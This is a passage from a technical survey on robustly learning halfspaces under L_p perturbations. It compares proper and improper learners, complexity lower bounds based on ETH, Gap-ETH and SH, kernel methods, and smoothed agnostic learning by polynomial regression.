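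The online learner is fast. Gentile trained ten digit classifiers on 7,291 scanned digits in about 6.5 minutes on a 447 MHz computer, with one pass over the data and about 225 corrections per digit. Only the restarts take a lot of computation, and their number is set by a worst-case bound that can be far higher than necessary, as the ten-point example shows. Diakonikolas and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how many restarts typical data would need.

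The algorithm is feasible for very large margins and loose targets. With γ = ν = 0.5 and δ = 1, M is 16, and without the coin, each draw is good with probability at least 1/2. About 157,000 runs are then enough to find a halfspace whose error at radius 0.25 is at most twice OPT_0.5.

### Earlier proper learners for L_2

The oldest of these algorithms uses exhaustive search to match the best error exactly. Ben-David and Simon, in *Efficient Learning of Linear Perceptrons*, go through every subset of at most k training examples, compute the maximum-margin halfspace for each separable subset, and keep the halfspace that classifies the most training examples correctly. With m training examples there are about m^k subsets, and m grows with 1/ε, so the running time contains a large power of 1/ε.

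The mistake-driven algorithm also searches for a short list of informative examples. It saves time by choosing only among the current mistakes, where the probability of finding a good example depends on δ instead of m. If δ is smaller than 1/m, then (1 + δ)b is less than b + 1, so the algorithm has to find the exact optimum on the sample and its running time becomes a power of m again. Allowing the error to grow by a small constant factor therefore removes 1/ε from the exponent.

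Diakonikolas and colleagues had already achieved this for L_2 in 2019, with a running time of poly(d/ε) · 2^Õ(1/(δγ²)), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. Their algorithm guesses the difference between w and w* directly instead of drawing examples.

It starts from w = 0 and looks at the training examples with margin at most γ/2 under w. If there are more than (1 + δ)b of them, then w* has a margin above γ on at least a fraction δ/2 of them. On each of those, ⟨w* − w, x⟩ is at least γ/2. The average of ⟨w* − w, x⟩² over all the misclassified examples is therefore at least

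(δ/2) · (γ/2)² = δγ²/8.

The misclassified inputs are therefore spread out along the direction w* − w. The algorithm computes the matrix of average products xᵢxⱼ over these inputs. Its eigenvectors are the main directions in which the inputs vary, and its eigenvalues add to at most 1 because the inputs have length at most 1. So for some k, the part of w* − w in the span of the top k eigenvectors has squared length at least kδγ²/8.

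The algorithm tries every value of k and every point on a fine grid in that k-dimensional space, and adds each point to w. A nearly correct guess lowers the squared distance to w* by about kδγ²/8. The squared distance starts at 1, so along a path of such guesses, the values of k add up to at most about 8/(δγ²). A grid in k dimensions has (1/(δγ))^O(k) points, and multiplying the number of points over the stages gives the stated running time.

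Both algorithms measure progress by the squared distance to w*, but the mistake-driven algorithm gets each direction from a training example, while the 2019 algorithm searches a grid for one. At δ = γ = 0.1, the 2019 algorithm may need to guess 8,000 coordinates. The mistake-driven algorithm, at the same final radius γ/2, needs 400 good draws. Reducing δ to 0.01 raises the number of coordinates to 80,000. The number of draws stays at 400, but the guaranteed chance of each good draw falls from 1/11 to 1/101. The 2019 paper notes that its method also works at radius 0.99γ, with larger constants. The newer algorithm is also simpler and extends to every L_p norm with p ≥ 2.

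### Accepting a much larger error

A learner can run even faster if it accepts several times the best error. For α well above 1, the 2019 paper gives a proper learner that runs in time poly(d) · (1/ε)^Õ(1/(αγ)²) and has error of order α · OPT_γ + ε. For γ = 0.01, raising α from near 1 to 10 reduces 1/(αγ)² from 10,000 to 100. However, an error of 10 · OPT_γ is better than random guessing only if OPT_γ is below 5%.

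This learner estimates the Chow parameters of w*, the d coordinates of the average of sign⟨w*, x⟩ · x. With a margin, these averages nearly determine the classifier. If another classifier disagrees with w* on a fraction OPT_γ + τ of the inputs, then at least a fraction τ of all inputs are disagreements with |⟨w*, x⟩| ≥ γ. Each of these inputs adds at least 2γ to the difference between the two parameter vectors along w*, so the vectors differ by at least 2τγ. An approximation with error αγ · OPT_γ is therefore accurate enough, and a known algorithm converts it into a halfspace.

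The average of yx over the data is a natural estimate, but wrong labels can shift it by up to 2 · OPT_γ, which is too much. As long as the unknown part of this shift is too large, some training input must have a component of order αγ in its direction, because only a fraction OPT_γ of the examples contribute to the shift. The learner guesses that input and removes its direction from the unknown part, which multiplies the unknown part's squared length by about 1 − (αγ)². After roughly log(1/(αγ))/(αγ)² correct guesses, almost the entire shift lies in the span of the guessed inputs, and the learner tries a grid of corrections there. To keep the dimension out of the exponent, the learner first randomly projects the data to order log(α/ε)/γ² dimensions, which approximately preserves most margins.

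At α of about 1/γ, no guessing is needed. Diakonikolas and colleagues credit the Perceptron with this factor, and the hinge loss from the section on label noise gives it in a few lines. The loss max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩/γ) is zero for w* on good examples and at most 1 + 1/γ on bad ones, so its minimum average is at most (1 + 1/γ) · OPT_γ. It is at least ν on any example with margin at most (1 − ν)γ. The minimizer's robust error at radius (1 − ν)γ is therefore at most

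(1 + 1/γ) · OPT_γ/ν.

This bound holds for every L_p norm. For γ = 0.1 and ν = 0.5, it equals 22 · OPT_γ. So if the best halfspace has a robust error of 0.5% at radius 0.1, convex optimization finds one whose robust error is at most 11% at radius 0.05.

The table below summarizes the tradeoff for L_2 margins, with ν fixed and constants omitted.

| Proper learner | Error, up to an added ε | Running time |
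|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and Simon | OPT_γ | poly(d) · (1/ε)^Õ(1/γ²) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019 | (1 + δ) · OPT_γ | poly(d/ε) · 2^Õ(1/(δγ²)) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020 | (1 + δ) · OPT_γ | poly(d/ε) · (1/δ)^O(1/γ²) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019 | α · OPT_γ | poly(d) · (1/ε)^Õ(1/(αγ)²) |
| Hinge loss or Perceptron | OPT_γ/γ | polynomial |

### What γ means for Gaussian data

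All these running times assume inputs in the unit ball. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that their results extend to larger domains, but must then depend on the domain's diameter. For common distributions, that dependence can cancel the benefit of a running time whose exponent does not contain d.

Suppose the d coordinates of an input are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The input then has L_2 length about √d, and fitting the data into the unit ball means dividing by about that much. An attack of radius r becomes

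γ ≈ r/√d,

so 1/(ν²γ²) becomes d/(ν²r²), and the running time is exponential in d. With d = 784 and r = ν = 0.1, the bound on M is 7.84 million.

A radius of 0.1 is not especially small for such data. The score ⟨w, x⟩ of a halfspace with ‖w‖₂ = 1 is Gaussian with variance 1, so about 8% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary, and every homogeneous halfspace has a robust risk of at least that much. The radius is small only relative to the length of the inputs, and most of that length comes from directions that do not affect the label.

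Under L_∞ the rescaling is milder because the largest of d Gaussian coordinates is only about √(2 ln d), or 3.65 for d = 784. The exponent of d then gains a factor of log d, so the running time grows faster than any polynomial in d but slower than an exponential.

A learner can avoid the exponential complexity under L_2 by using the shape of the distribution instead of a worst-case margin. For a family of distributions that includes this Gaussian, *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives a learner that needs d^Õ(1/ε²) examples, which is polynomial in d for any fixed ε.

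## Why L_∞ perturbations cost more than L_2: lower bounds for proper learners

With the slack ν and the approximation factor fixed, the mistake-driven algorithm takes time 2^O(1/γ²) · poly(d/ε) under L_2 perturbations and d^O(1/γ²) · poly(1/ε) under L_∞. Both are polynomial in d for a fixed γ, but the exponent of d grows as γ shrinks only under L_∞. At γ = 0.1, ignoring the constant in the exponent, doubling d multiplies d^(1/γ²) by 2^100, or about 10^30.

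In 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that proper learners cannot avoid this growth, assuming a hypothesis about the difficulty of 3SAT. New algorithms refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. The proof's main step is a reduction that does not depend on the hypothesis, so it still limits what an L_∞ learner can do. The corresponding lower bound for L_2 needs only a weaker hypothesis, which may well be true.

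### From 3SAT to running times

NP-hardness is too coarse for this comparison. It suggests that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it does not distinguish a running time of 2^n from one of 2^√n. Finer lower bounds start from an assumption about the specific running time some problem requires.

The usual choice is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of n true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an OR of at most three variables or their negations. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, is that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^o(n), where the exponent o(n) grows more slowly than n.

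Suppose a reduction turns each 3SAT formula with n variables into a learning problem with 1/γ² = n. A learner that runs in time 2^((1/γ)^1.5) would solve 3SAT in time 2^(n^0.75), which contradicts ETH. If the reduction produced a smaller margin, with 1/γ² = n², the same learner would take time 2^(n^1.5), which does not contradict ETH. So a tight lower bound requires a reduction that keeps the margin as large as possible.

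Ruling out approximate learners requires a stronger hardness assumption. A learner with factor 1.5 can only distinguish data sets whose best errors differ by more than a factor of 1.5, so the original problem must have a gap as well. Gap-ETH is the assumption that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses.

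Both hypotheses are false. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic that solve 3SAT in time

2^O(n · log log n / √log n).

An exact algorithm also distinguishes the two cases of Gap-ETH, so that hypothesis is false too. The improvement is slight, since log log n / √log n is about 0.97 for a million variables, with logarithms to base 2. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) notes that such a bound does not show whether the algorithm is faster than older ones on instances small enough to write down.

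Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the assumption that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(n^(1−c)) for any constant c > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with SH because they do not reduce the exponent by a fixed power of n. Many lower bounds based on ETH therefore still hold under SH, with a slightly smaller exponent.

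### The L_2 lower bound

In 2019, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved under ETH that a proper L_2 learner with any constant approximation factor needs time of about

2^((1/γ)^(2−o(1))),

where o(1) tends to zero as γ shrinks. The bound holds even if the halfspace only needs a small ordinary error, and even if the running time may depend on 1/ε in any way.

The reduction starts from a problem in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of values and each constraint lists the allowed pairs of values for two variables. The halfspace has one weight for every constraint and every pair of values that the constraint allows. An assignment that satisfies all the constraints corresponds to weight 1 on the pair it uses for each constraint and 0 on the other pairs. The training examples require that:

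- no weight is negative;
- the weights belonging to each constraint add up to at least 1;
- for each variable and value, the weights of all pairs that give the variable this value add up to at most 0.

For each variable, the intended halfspace violates the last requirement only at the assigned value. If the constraints use different values for the same variable, the halfspace violates the requirement at each of those values. To recover an assignment from a halfspace with few violations, the proof gives each variable a random value from those at which the halfspace violates the requirement.

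With N constraints, the intended weight vector has N entries equal to 1, so its L_2 length is about √N. Scaling it to length 1 reduces each of these entries to about 1/√N. Each training example involves a bounded number of coordinates, so if the requirements have a little slack, the margin γ is of order 1/√N and 1/γ² is of order N.

The gap comes from a theorem of Moshkovitz and Raz about probabilistically checkable proofs. It turns a formula with s variables and clauses into a problem with s^(1+o(1)) constraints. If the formula is satisfiable, some assignment satisfies all the constraints. Otherwise, no assignment satisfies more than a small fraction of them. A learner that ran in time 2^((1/γ)^1.98) would thus solve 3SAT in about 2^(s^0.99) time, which contradicts SH as well as ETH.

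Brunner and colleagues' general theorem about reductions covers this one, including for randomized algorithms, although they do not discuss halfspaces. The sharper bound that excludes every running time of 2^o(1/γ²) no longer follows, because it relied on Gap-ETH.

The bound is informative for γ between about 1/√d and 1/√log d, or roughly 0.01 to 0.3 at d = 10,000. For larger γ, the 2019 algorithm is polynomial in d. For smaller γ, solving robust ERM exactly on about d/ε² examples takes time 2^O(d/ε²), which is less than the bound would require.

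A related theorem in the same paper assumes, instead of ETH, that randomized algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems efficiently. Under this assumption, no proper learner running in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/γ can guarantee a constant approximation factor, or even one that grows like a power of log(1/γ). If the Sliding Scale Conjecture also holds, no such learner can guarantee a factor of (1/γ)^c for some small constant c. The Perceptron achieves a factor of 1/γ, and the paper leaves open whether a polynomial-time proper learner could achieve √(1/γ).

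### The same reduction in other norms

The 2020 theorems cover only p ≥ 2. For p < 2, changing the norm in the 2019 reduction gives a lower bound. We derive this step here, and it is not a published theorem.

The training examples in the reduction have L_1 norm at most 1, so they fit into the unit L_p ball for every p ≥ 1. The intended weight vector has N equal entries, and its L_q norm is about N^(1/q). After scaling, the margin is of order N^(−1/q), and the lower bound under SH becomes

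2^((1/γ)^(q−o(1))).

For p = 2, this is the 2019 bound. For p = 1.5, q = 3, so at γ = 0.1 the quantity in the exponent is about 1,000, compared with 100 for p = 2, ignoring constants.

For p = 1, the dual norm is the largest weight, which is already 1, so no scaling is needed and the margin stays constant however many constraints there are. As a result, for every constant approximation factor there is a fixed, though very small, radius at which proper learning against L_1 perturbations is NP-hard. At a fixed radius, L_1 perturbations are therefore harder for proper learners than L_∞ perturbations.

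For L_∞ perturbations, q = 1 and the reduction gives a margin of only 1/N. The resulting lower bound, 2^((1/γ)^(1−o(1))), is far below the mistake-driven algorithm's running time of d^O(1/γ²).

### Why local constraints give too small a margin

The L_∞ theorem of 2020 is that, under Gap-ETH, there is a constant slack ν > 0 for which no proper learner with approximation factor 1.5 runs in time

f(1/γ) · d^o(1/γ²) · poly(1/ε),

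whatever the function f. The proof starts from Label Cover, where each of k left vertices chooses a label and a right vertex is covered if its neighbours' labels all translate to the same right label. Let n be the total number of vertex–label pairs. Trying every labeling takes time of about n^k.

Manurangsi had shown under Gap-ETH that no algorithm with running time f(k) · n^o(k) can distinguish instances where some labeling covers every right vertex from instances where, under every labeling, only a small fraction of right vertices have even two neighbours whose labels agree. To turn the exponent k into 1/γ², the reduction must have a margin of order 1/√k.

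Earlier reductions cannot provide this. The intended halfspace has one positive weight for each of the k left vertices, and its L_1 norm must be 1, so each weight is 1/k. If an example tests only a few vertices, the corresponding weights add up to a small multiple of 1/k.

Making the examples easier to satisfy does not help. Suppose k = 100 and we want a margin of 0.1. One type of example tests whether the weights of a left vertex add up to at least 0.01. To give the intended halfspace a margin of 0.1 on this example, we must add 0.1 to the difference between that sum and 0.01. A halfspace that gives the vertex no weight then still has a margin of 0.09, so a learner with slightly more than 10% slack in the radius could pass the test without choosing any labels.

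### Testing many constraints with random signs

Diakonikolas and colleagues instead use examples that involve every left vertex. They divide the right vertices into groups so that each left vertex has exactly one neighbour in each group. If every right vertex has Δ neighbours, a group contains k/Δ right vertices. The main type of training example is then built as follows:

1. Choose a group at random.
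2. Choose a random sign, +1 or −1, for every pair of a right vertex in the group and a right label.
3. For each left vertex u and label σ, find u's neighbour in the group and the right label that σ translates to there. Set the coordinate (u, σ) to the sign of that pair.
4. Give the example the label +1.

Coordinates that lead to the same pair share a sign, so their contribution to the score is the sum of their weights times that sign.

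If the labeling covers every right vertex, the Δ neighbours of each right vertex all map to the same pair, so their weights of 1/k add up to Δ/k. There are k/Δ such totals. If no two neighbours agree, there are k separate totals of 1/k.

The sum of T independent random signs has a standard deviation of √T, and by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian when T is large. The standard deviation of the score is therefore

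(Δ/k) · √(k/Δ) = √(Δ/k) for the good labeling,

(1/k) · √k = √(1/k) for the bad one.

Both halfspaces have the same total weight, but the good one's scores are more spread out because its weight is split into fewer, larger pieces. The next table gives the numbers for k = 100 and Δ = 4, with probabilities from the Gaussian approximation.

| | Good labeling | Bad labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Number of totals | 25 | 100 |
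| Size of each total | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a score above 0.2 | 16% | 2% |
| Chance of a score above 0.05 | 40% | 31% |

Every coordinate of the example in the construction is +1 or −1, so the example lies in the unit L_∞ ball but has L_2 length √d. To fit it in the unit L_2 ball, we would have to divide it by √d, which would make 1/γ² grow in proportion to d. The construction therefore does not conflict with the faster L_2 algorithm.

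The proof of the theorem sets γ to about a quarter of the good standard deviation, so the good halfspace gets about 60% of the random-sign examples wrong. It also sets Δ to about 160,000, which makes the bad standard deviation a hundredth of γ. In a bad instance, every halfspace that spreads its weight evenly enough over the left vertices gets more than 96% of these examples wrong, 1.6 times the good halfspace's error.

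### Keeping the weight spread out

Random signs alone are not enough, because a halfspace could put all its weight on a single pair (u, σ). Its score would then be +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it would get half the examples right without any consistent labeling, which is more than the intended 40%.

Further examples prevent this. Some require every set of left vertices to carry close to its proportional share of the weight. Others require that no small set of totals be much larger than its share or noticeably negative. An extra coordinate with an intended weight of 1/2 supplies the constants in these requirements, and the label weights make up the other half.

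Each of these examples is much more frequent than all the random-sign examples together, so a halfspace that violates even one of these frequent examples makes more errors than the theorem allows.

The remaining step is to recover a labeling from a halfspace that does well. Because the signs are independent, the average squared score equals the sum of the squared totals. In the table's example, this sum is 25 · 0.04² = 0.04 for the good labeling and 100 · 0.01² = 0.01 for the bad one.

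Each squared total expands into the squares of the left vertices' contributions plus cross terms. The squares add up to at most 1/k, provided no left vertex has a weight of more than 1/k. (The proof removes the few vertices that exceed this and shows that the sum of the squared totals remains large enough.) Anything above 1/k must come from the cross terms, which are products of two neighbours' weights on labels that translate to the same right label.

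The proof then gives each left vertex a random label, with probabilities proportional to the weights. If the halfspace does well on the random-sign examples, the products are large, so two neighbours are likely to agree at a constant fraction of right vertices. In a bad instance, no labeling achieves this, so no halfspace does well.

### What the L_∞ reduction shows without Gap-ETH

With Gap-ETH refuted, the 2020 theorem no longer gives a lower bound by itself. But its reduction still turns any fast L_∞ learner into a fast algorithm for the gap version of Label Cover.

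Suppose an L_∞ learner had a running time like that of the L_2 algorithm, f(1/γ) · poly(d/ε). In the reduction, 1/γ is of order √k and ε can be as small as n^(−O(√k)), because the random-sign examples are so rare. The learner would then solve the gap version of Label Cover in time

g(k) · n^O(√k)

for some function g, compared with about n^k for trying every labeling. If no algorithm is that fast, the exponent of d in an L_∞ learner must grow as γ shrinks, and L_∞ perturbations really are harder than L_2 ones for proper learners. This assumption is weaker than the lower bound of n^Ω(k) that Gap-ETH implied, but it is still unproved.

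SH does not seem enough to justify it. Since g can be any function, k has to stay fixed in the argument while n grows. Reducing the exponent from k to √k then saves only a constant factor, while SH rules out only savings of a fixed power.

The closest available support concerns exact problems. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) describes a hypothesis by Szeider about finding cliques in graphs whose vertices form a k × k grid. The hypothesis implies that no algorithm finds a clique of size k in an n-vertex graph in time F(k) · n^o(k), and the new 3SAT algorithms are not known to contradict it. The L_∞ reduction needs the same kind of bound for a gap problem, which this result does not provide.

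Among problems with lower bounds based on ETH, the new algorithms speed up those that have a sufficiently compact translation into 3SAT, as *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives such a translation for the problem of turning a graph into separate cliques with at most k edge changes, and so obtains an algorithm that ETH would have ruled out. Someone may still find a compact translation for Label Cover or robust learning, which could weaken the case for the L_∞ bound in the same way.

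### Slack, error and the requirement to return a halfspace

Even under Gap-ETH, the L_∞ theorem covers only a very small slack in the radius. With Δ = 160,000, the proof's formula ν = (0.1/Δ)⁴ gives a slack of about 1.5 × 10^(−25). The theorem therefore does not apply to a learner allowed 10% slack, although choosing the constants more carefully might extend it to a larger slack.

Diakonikolas and colleagues left open the case of large slack, such as ν = 0.9, and the case ν = 1, where the halfspace needs only a small ordinary error. No later paper appears to have settled either case. The random-sign examples would still work with a large slack, since bad scores are typically a hundredth of γ. The difficulty is with the examples that keep the weight spread out, because a learner with more slack can satisfy them with uneven weights.

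The L_2 bound gives a partial answer, again derived here. Randomly rotating the inputs of the hard L_2 data leaves the ordinary error of the best halfspace unchanged. The rotation also spreads each input's length over all d coordinates, so with high probability no coordinate exceeds about √(log d / d). The L_1 norm of a weight vector of length 1 is at most √d. After rescaling for the L_∞ problem, the margin is therefore smaller than the L_2 margin by a factor of at most about √log d.

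This loss is too small to affect the bound under SH. A proper L_∞ learner therefore needs about 2^((1/γ)^(2−o(1))) time for every slack up to ν = 1 and every constant approximation factor. For large slack, it remains open whether the exponent of d must also grow as γ shrinks.

The random-sign method also cannot rule out learners with an approximation factor of 2 or more. Since positive and negative scores are equally likely, even the intended halfspace gets at least half of the random-sign examples wrong, so no halfspace can have more than twice its error on these examples.

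The hard L_∞ data require an ε of about d^(−O(1/γ)), whereas a constant ε is enough for the L_2 bound. The L_∞ theorem excludes only learners whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε, so it does not rule out one that takes time poly(d) · (1/ε)^O(1/γ). For a fixed target such as ε = 0.01, that running time would be a fixed polynomial in d times a factor that depends only on γ.

Like the basic Label Cover reduction, both reductions apply only to proper learners. Under L_2 perturbations, improper learners achieve low ordinary error faster than the lower bound for proper learners.

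## Outputting something other than a halfspace: kernels and randomly perturbed benchmarks

A learner that may return any classifier can beat the lower bound for L_2 perturbations. In 2019, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved under the Exponential Time Hypothesis that proper learners need about 2^((1/γ)^(2−o(1))) time, even for a small ordinary error. That hypothesis turned out to be false, but a weaker one still implies the bound. *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan, 2010) gives an improper learner whose exponent is only about 1/γ. It works for every distribution on the unit ball, and its ordinary error is at most OPT_γ + ε.

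### Replacing the step with a polynomial

Let the labels be 0 and 1. A halfspace's output is then a step function of the score ⟨w, x⟩ that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The method replaces the step with the sigmoid

φ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−4La))

and treats φ(⟨w, x⟩) as the probability of predicting 1. If L = ln(2/ε − 1)/(4γ), the sigmoid is at least 1 − ε/2 for scores above γ and at most ε/2 for scores below −γ. An example that w classifies correctly with a margin above γ then costs at most ε/2, and any other example costs at most 1. The expected error of the best sigmoid is therefore at most OPT_γ + ε/2.

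Finding the best w for the sigmoid is not a convex problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore approximate the sigmoid by a polynomial p(a) = β₀ + β₁a + β₂a² + …. Each power ⟨w, x⟩^j is a weighted sum of products of j coordinates of x, so p(⟨w, x⟩) is a linear function of these products. If the learner treats every product as a feature and chooses the feature weights freely, the problem becomes convex, but the search space becomes much larger because most choices of feature weights do not correspond to any w.

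The learner never has to list the features. It uses the kernel

K(x, x′) = 1/(1 − ½⟨x, x′⟩) = 1 + ½⟨x, x′⟩ + ¼⟨x, x′⟩² + …,

which equals the inner product of the two feature lists when each product of j coordinates has the scale factor 2^(−j/2). The learner considers functions f(x) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) with squared norm at most B in the feature space, and minimizes the average of |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ|. This is a convex problem with one unknown per training example. A well-chosen threshold then turns f into a classifier whose error is no larger than this average.

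The bound B must be at least Σ βⱼ²2^j to include p. The sigmoid becomes steeper as γ shrinks, so p needs a higher degree, and its coefficients can grow exponentially with the degree. The proof sets B to about e^(7L·ln(2L/ε)), and the learner needs on the order of B/ε² examples. For γ = ε = 0.1, L is about 7.4 and B is about 10^112. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that their constants are far from tight and recommend choosing B by cross-validation, because many data sets may need a much smaller value.

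### How much time the larger output class saves

According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, Birnbaum and Shalev-Shwartz extended the improper approach in 2012 to learners that accept an error of α · OPT_γ + ε. The table compares the two kinds of learner for L_2 margins. Õ hides logarithmic factors in 1/γ and 1/ε.

| | Proper | Improper |
|---|---|---|
| Time for error OPT_γ + ε | poly(d) · (1/ε)^Õ(1/γ²) (Ben-David and Simon) | poly(d/ε) · 2^Õ(1/γ) (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues) |
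| Time for error α · OPT_γ + ε | poly(d) · (1/ε)^Õ(1/(αγ)²) (Diakonikolas and colleagues) | poly(d/ε) · 2^Õ(1/(αγ)) (Birnbaum and Shalev-Shwartz) |
| Number of examples | about 1/(ε²γ²) | poly(1/ε) · 2^Õ(1/(αγ)) |

For γ = 0.01 and α = 10, the exponent is about 10 for the improper learner and 100 for the proper one, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the improper learner also needs exponentially many examples, because it searches a much larger space of functions. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest that their proper learners may be faster for moderate γ.

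Under a cryptographic assumption about lattices, no learner of either kind can run in time polynomial in 1/γ and 1/ε. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive this from Klivans and Sherstov's theorem that efficient algorithms cannot learn intersections of k halfspaces over strings of n signs, even from clean labels, when k is a small power of n. Such an intersection labels a point positive only if all k halfspaces do.

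Suppose an intersection of k halfspaces labels all the data correctly. Then each halfspace labels every positive point correctly, and at least one also labels at least 1/k of the negative points correctly. Either this halfspace or the classifier that always answers "negative" has an error of at most 1/2 − 1/(2k²), so an agnostic learner for single halfspaces would find a classifier slightly better than guessing. Boosting would combine many such classifiers into a weighted vote that classifies the intersection accurately. The halfspaces in the theorem have integer weights of polynomial size, so their margins are at least one over a polynomial in n, and a learner that ran in time polynomial in 1/γ would contradict the theorem. The proof does not rule out a running time such as 2^√(1/γ), and the paper leaves open whether the exponent 1/γ is optimal.

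Polynomials also help under L_∞ perturbations, by an argument derived here. Inputs in the unit L_∞ ball can have L_2 length √d, so the kernel bound no longer applies. But the scores still lie between −1 and 1 by Hölder's inequality, so a polynomial p of degree D = Õ(1/γ) approximates the sigmoid. The learner can list all products of up to D coordinates, of which there are about d^D, and fit their weights by linear programming. It reaches an ordinary error of OPT_γ + ε in time d^Õ(1/γ), whereas the exponent in the mistake-driven algorithm's running time grows like 1/γ². For fixed γ and ε the time is polynomial in d, which settles the constant-radius case that Daniely's theorem left open for improper learners.

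### A low error does not make the output robust

All these improper learners guarantee only that the learned classifier's error on unperturbed inputs matches OPT_γ, so an adversary may still fool the classifier easily.

For example, let half the inputs be at 0.5 with label + and half at −0.5 with label −. The halfspace sign(x) is robust at every radius below 0.5. The sign of the cubic x(x² − 0.24) also labels both inputs correctly, but it gives the label − to every point between 0 and 0.489, so an adversary can fool it by moving the input 0.5 to 0.48.

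The bound on the norm of f gives almost no protection, because it only limits the slope of f to order √B. With B at about 10^112, f could go from 0 to 1 over a distance of about 10^(−56).

Training against the adversary would keep the problem convex, because the worst loss over a set of perturbations is still a convex function of the feature weights. But the learner would have to find the worst perturbation for a high-degree polynomial, which is intractable in general. For Gaussian and log-concave inputs, learners can repair fragile polynomials after training, as a later section explains.

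### Competing with a randomly perturbed halfspace

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, weaken the benchmark with random perturbations instead of worst-case ones. Let z be a vector of independent Gaussians with variance 1. The smoothed benchmark is

opt_σ = min over halfspaces h of Pr[h(x + σz) ≠ y].

The learner sees the original examples and must achieve ordinary error at most opt_σ + ε on the original distribution. The noise affects only the halfspace it competes with. Setting σ = 0 gives ordinary agnostic learning, and as σ grows, the benchmark's predictions depend less on x.

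For a halfspace with ‖w‖₂ = 1, the noise adds a Gaussian with standard deviation σ to the score, whatever the dimension. If x has signed distance s from the boundary, the noisy prediction is wrong with probability Φ(−s/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below t. The next table compares this with the other two kinds of error.

| Signed distance s | Ordinary error | Error under noise, σ = 0.1 | Robust error, γ = 0.2 |
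|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.067 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.309 | 1 |
| −0.05 | 1 | 0.691 | 1 |
| −0.3 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

The curve Φ(s/σ) is another smooth replacement for the step, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues already analysed it as an alternative to the sigmoid. The 2024 results also cover unbounded inputs with sub-Gaussian tails, which fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's in every direction. They extend to classifiers that depend on several directions, such as intersections of halfspaces.

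The algorithm is L_1 polynomial regression. With labels +1 and −1, it finds the polynomial p of degree D that minimizes the average of |p(xᵢ) − yᵢ|, then predicts sign(p(x) − t) for the best threshold t between −1 and 1.

Let T(x) be the average of h(x + σz) over the noise, where h is the best halfspace for the benchmark. Each wrong prediction of h differs from the label by 2, and averaging over the noise before comparing with the label cannot increase the expected difference, so E|T(x) − y| is at most 2 · opt_σ. If a polynomial p is within 2ε of T on average, then E|p(x) − y| is at most 2 · opt_σ + 2ε. A random threshold misclassifies an example with probability at most half of |p(x) − y|, so the best threshold has error at most opt_σ + ε. The running time therefore depends on the degree a polynomial needs to approximate T.

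### Why smoothing lowers the degree

A low-degree polynomial cannot closely approximate a function near a jump, and an arbitrary distribution can put most of its inputs there. Smoothing removes the jump. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (Koehler and Wu, 2025) measures the effect with the Fourier transform, which represents a function as a combination of waves. Averaging over the noise multiplies the wave of frequency ξ by e^(−σ²ξ²/2), so frequencies well above √(2 ln(1/ε))/σ contribute almost nothing to T.

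Now let p be the polynomial of degree D that is closest to T in mean square, and let r = T − p. Because p is the closest, r is uncorrelated with every power of the score up to D, so the Fourier transform of r, weighted by the data distribution, and its first D derivatives are all zero at frequency zero. For sub-Gaussian data, the transform stays tiny up to frequencies of order √D.

The mean squared error of p is the overlap between this transform and the transform of T. Once √D is above the highest frequency that matters in T, the overlap is negligible. A degree of order log(1/ε)/σ² is therefore enough, up to logarithmic factors, and the running time is

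d^(Õ(1/σ²) · log(1/ε)).

The degree in the 2024 paper was polynomial in 1/ε, so Koehler and Wu greatly reduce the degree needed for high accuracy. They also handle inputs with exponential tails, a case Chandrasekaran and colleagues had left open, although the degree then grows to about (1/(εσ))^O(1/σ). For inputs in the unit ball, the degree falls to order 1/σ, up to logarithmic factors.

A smoothed learner is also a margin learner. If a halfspace classifies an example correctly with a margin above γ, the noise reverses the prediction with probability at most e^(−γ²/(2σ²)). Therefore

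opt_σ ≤ OPT_γ + e^(−γ²/(2σ²)).

Setting σ = γ/√(2 ln(1/ε)) makes the last term equal to ε. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, σ ≈ 0.033. The degree on the unit ball is then about 1/γ, as in the kernel method.

For intersections of k halfspaces, the extra term is at most k times as large. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use this bound to learn intersections with margin γ in the agnostic setting from k^poly(log k/(γε)) examples. The best earlier algorithm took time exponential in k.

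### A nearly matching lower bound

Diakonikolas and Kane (2026), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning*, proved that for σ ≥ ε, statistical query algorithms need complexity

d^Ω(1/σ² + log(1/ε)),

even when the inputs are Gaussian. In the upper bound, the exponent is the product of the two terms instead of their sum. At σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the sum is about 105 and the product about 460.

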